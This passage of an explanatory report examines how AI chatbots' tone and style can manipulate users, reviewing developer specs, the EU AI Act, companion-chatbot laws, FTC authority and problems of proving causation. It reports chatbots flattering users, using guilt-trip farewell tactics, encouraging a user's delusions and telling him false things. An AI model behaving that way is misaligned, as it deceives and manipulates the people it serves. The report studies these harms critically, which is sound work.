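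Parts of this procedure have precedents. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares an August version of ChatGPT's default model with one released on 3 October, on benchmarks that include emotional reliance. OpenAI reports that the update cut replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. These figures measure replies, so they do not show whether users became less dependent.

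Testing also has to continue after release. In June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. That version was meant to improve the length of replies, but automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

The largest developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that this version drops most of the earlier style rules and that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec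 regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should instead follow users' preferences more closely.

OpenAI separates style from accuracy fairly precisely. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that tone is a weak default, which the model may change in response to hints in the conversation. Truthfulness and objectivity are stronger defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and OpenAI writes that they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Under this rule, a user who writes warmly may get a warmer agent, but not one that agrees more. This is the right rule for the problem Ibrahim and colleagues found, though it is unclear whether training can enforce it.

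Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the October version similar to its predecessor, with the same order of authority. OpenAI cut back passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity along with the rest of the style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a stylistic preference. He has a point, because if care for the user is only a matter of tone, an agent can satisfy it with kind words.

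OpenAI commits to optimising replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but this wording leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. A later update, listed in the release notes for March 2026, fits the commitment. It was meant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which resembles the most effective farewell tactic. The notes don't show how much this phrasing fell.

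The October 2025 version added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI placed it at the root level, where neither users nor developers can override it. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), personalization should never override any principle stronger than a style guideline. OpenAI makes this and related commitments for ChatGPT but only encourages outside developers, such as the airline, to adopt them. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version left this part unchanged. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

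Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on rules. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which rules out even white lies. It does not want Claude to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that is not in their interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because it does them good. It may give emotional support to a person who relies on it, while showing that it cares whether the person has other support. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution counts that as a warning sign. The airline's sale to Tomas would probably fail that test. Like OpenAI's document, the constitution describes how the models are meant to behave and is not evidence of how they actually behave.

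### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 and comes closest to banning manipulation by AI outright. Its first paragraph has several conditions, and a regulator has to establish all of them:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision.
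- The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it has the same threshold of significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

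The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025, though they do not bind courts. According to the guidelines, a system can fall under the first ban if it learned manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody designed them, so a company could not defend a guilt trip merely by showing that no employee wrote it. The guidelines also count psychological harm, and give the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent.

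Neither ban would probably help Tomas. The guidelines do not count loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it. They leave open whether exploiting it could fall under the first ban, but a €65 loss is unlikely to reach that ban's harm threshold. The airline's lawyers would also have to consider the word "group", since the same sale to 100,000 lonely customers would cost those customers €6.5 million in total. It is uncertain how regulators will treat many small losses.

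The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older law, may suit the case better because it prohibits practices that distort consumers' decisions about purchases and has no threshold of significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, as it is to Tomas.

### Laws on companion chatbots

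California, New York and China have written rules specifically for agents that act as companions. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures in December 2025, and the final interim measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The table uses the December draft for China.

| | New York | California | China (draft) |
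|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the agent is AI | At the start and every three hours | Where a reasonable person could be misled | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence |
| Breaks | None required | A reminder every three hours, for known minors | A reminder after two hours of continuous use |
| Leaving the conversation | No rule | No rule | Providers may not obstruct users who want to leave |
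| Dependence | No rule | No general rule | Providers may not make it a design goal |

Both American laws also require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, people injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The American laws thus rely mainly on reminders, the measure with the weakest evidence that it limits attachment. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using an agent, but legislators removed that provision. Both laws also exempt agents used only for customer service, so they probably allow the airline's agent to keep asking about Tomas's sister.

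The Chinese draft addresses manner much more directly. It covers services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles to interact emotionally with users. It would forbid "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions and require a service to stop promptly when the user asks to leave. The pretended restraint and the plea not to leave would be hard to defend under such a rule. Vague terms such as "emotional traps" would also give officials a great deal of discretion.

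### Consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no federal law on manipulative chatbots, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in general. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

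A deception claim fits an agent that claims feelings or abilities it lacks in order to sell something. It fits poorly when every statement is true, as in the offer to Tomas, unless the secret matching counts as a misleading omission. An unfairness claim could cover emotional pressure even without a false statement, but the FTC would have to show substantial injury, and eighty extra seconds in an app is a minor one. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. These orders gather information and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

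States can also sue. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The allegation most relevant to communication style is that ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions. Others concern the content of its answers, such as dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for young users.

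### Proving that the tone did the harm

Even the complaint about delusions involves both style and content. ChatGPT praised Brooks and told him false things, such as that he had discovered critical internet vulnerabilities. The same falsehood might have misled him even in a cold tone, and a warm reply might have done no harm if it had corrected him.

Freel and colleagues describe two things a claimant has to show. The first is cause in fact, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The second is proximate causation, meaning that the harm was close enough to the conduct, and foreseeable enough, for the defendant to be held responsible. Experiments on tone mostly help to show foreseeability. Cause in fact is harder to prove because nobody can observe what the same person would have done after the same advice in a plainer tone.

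The quiz by Yazan and colleagues shows how hard it is to prove causation. Suppose again that warmth raises acceptance of a wrong answer from 50 to 67 percent, and that it never makes anyone less likely to accept one. Of every 67 people who accepted the warm agent's error, 50 would also have accepted it from the neutral agent, so the tone made the difference for 17, about a quarter. An American civil court usually asks whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, any one claimant would lose, although the warm style had misled many people. To win on statistics alone, a claimant would need to show that the style more than doubled acceptance. The farewell tactics had effects that large, but on how many messages people sent and how long they stayed. For the gravest harms, such as suicide, no experiment could ethically measure the effect.

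Records of ordinary use do not show whether a change to an agent caused harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In conversations that users had submitted as feedback, these signs became more common over time. The paper does not attribute the increase to any particular model version, because the people who send feedback may have changed, or their trust in AI may have grown. A claimant who cited a rise in complaints after a company made its agent friendlier would face the same objection.

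Researchers can isolate tone by writing the replies in advance, so every version contains the same facts and arguments. The experiment that Freel and colleagues propose would need that control to be convincing. For a real conversation, a company could rerun the model from the disputed message without the style setting. If the bad advice disappears, the setting changed the content, and the claimant no longer has to separate the effect of tone from the effect of content. If the advice remains, the company still can't tell from the rerun whether the user would have followed it without the style setting.

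Regulators have an easier task than individual claimants because both Article 5 and the FTC's unfairness test cover likely harm as well as actual harm. A well-run experiment on many users could meet that standard without proving harm to any particular user. Usually only the company can run such an experiment on the actual product, and it has a reason not to, because a bad result could later be used as evidence against it. Freel and colleagues therefore want regulation to require developers to record and justify the personality traits they choose and to disclose their tests of competing versions, particularly in high-risk uses.
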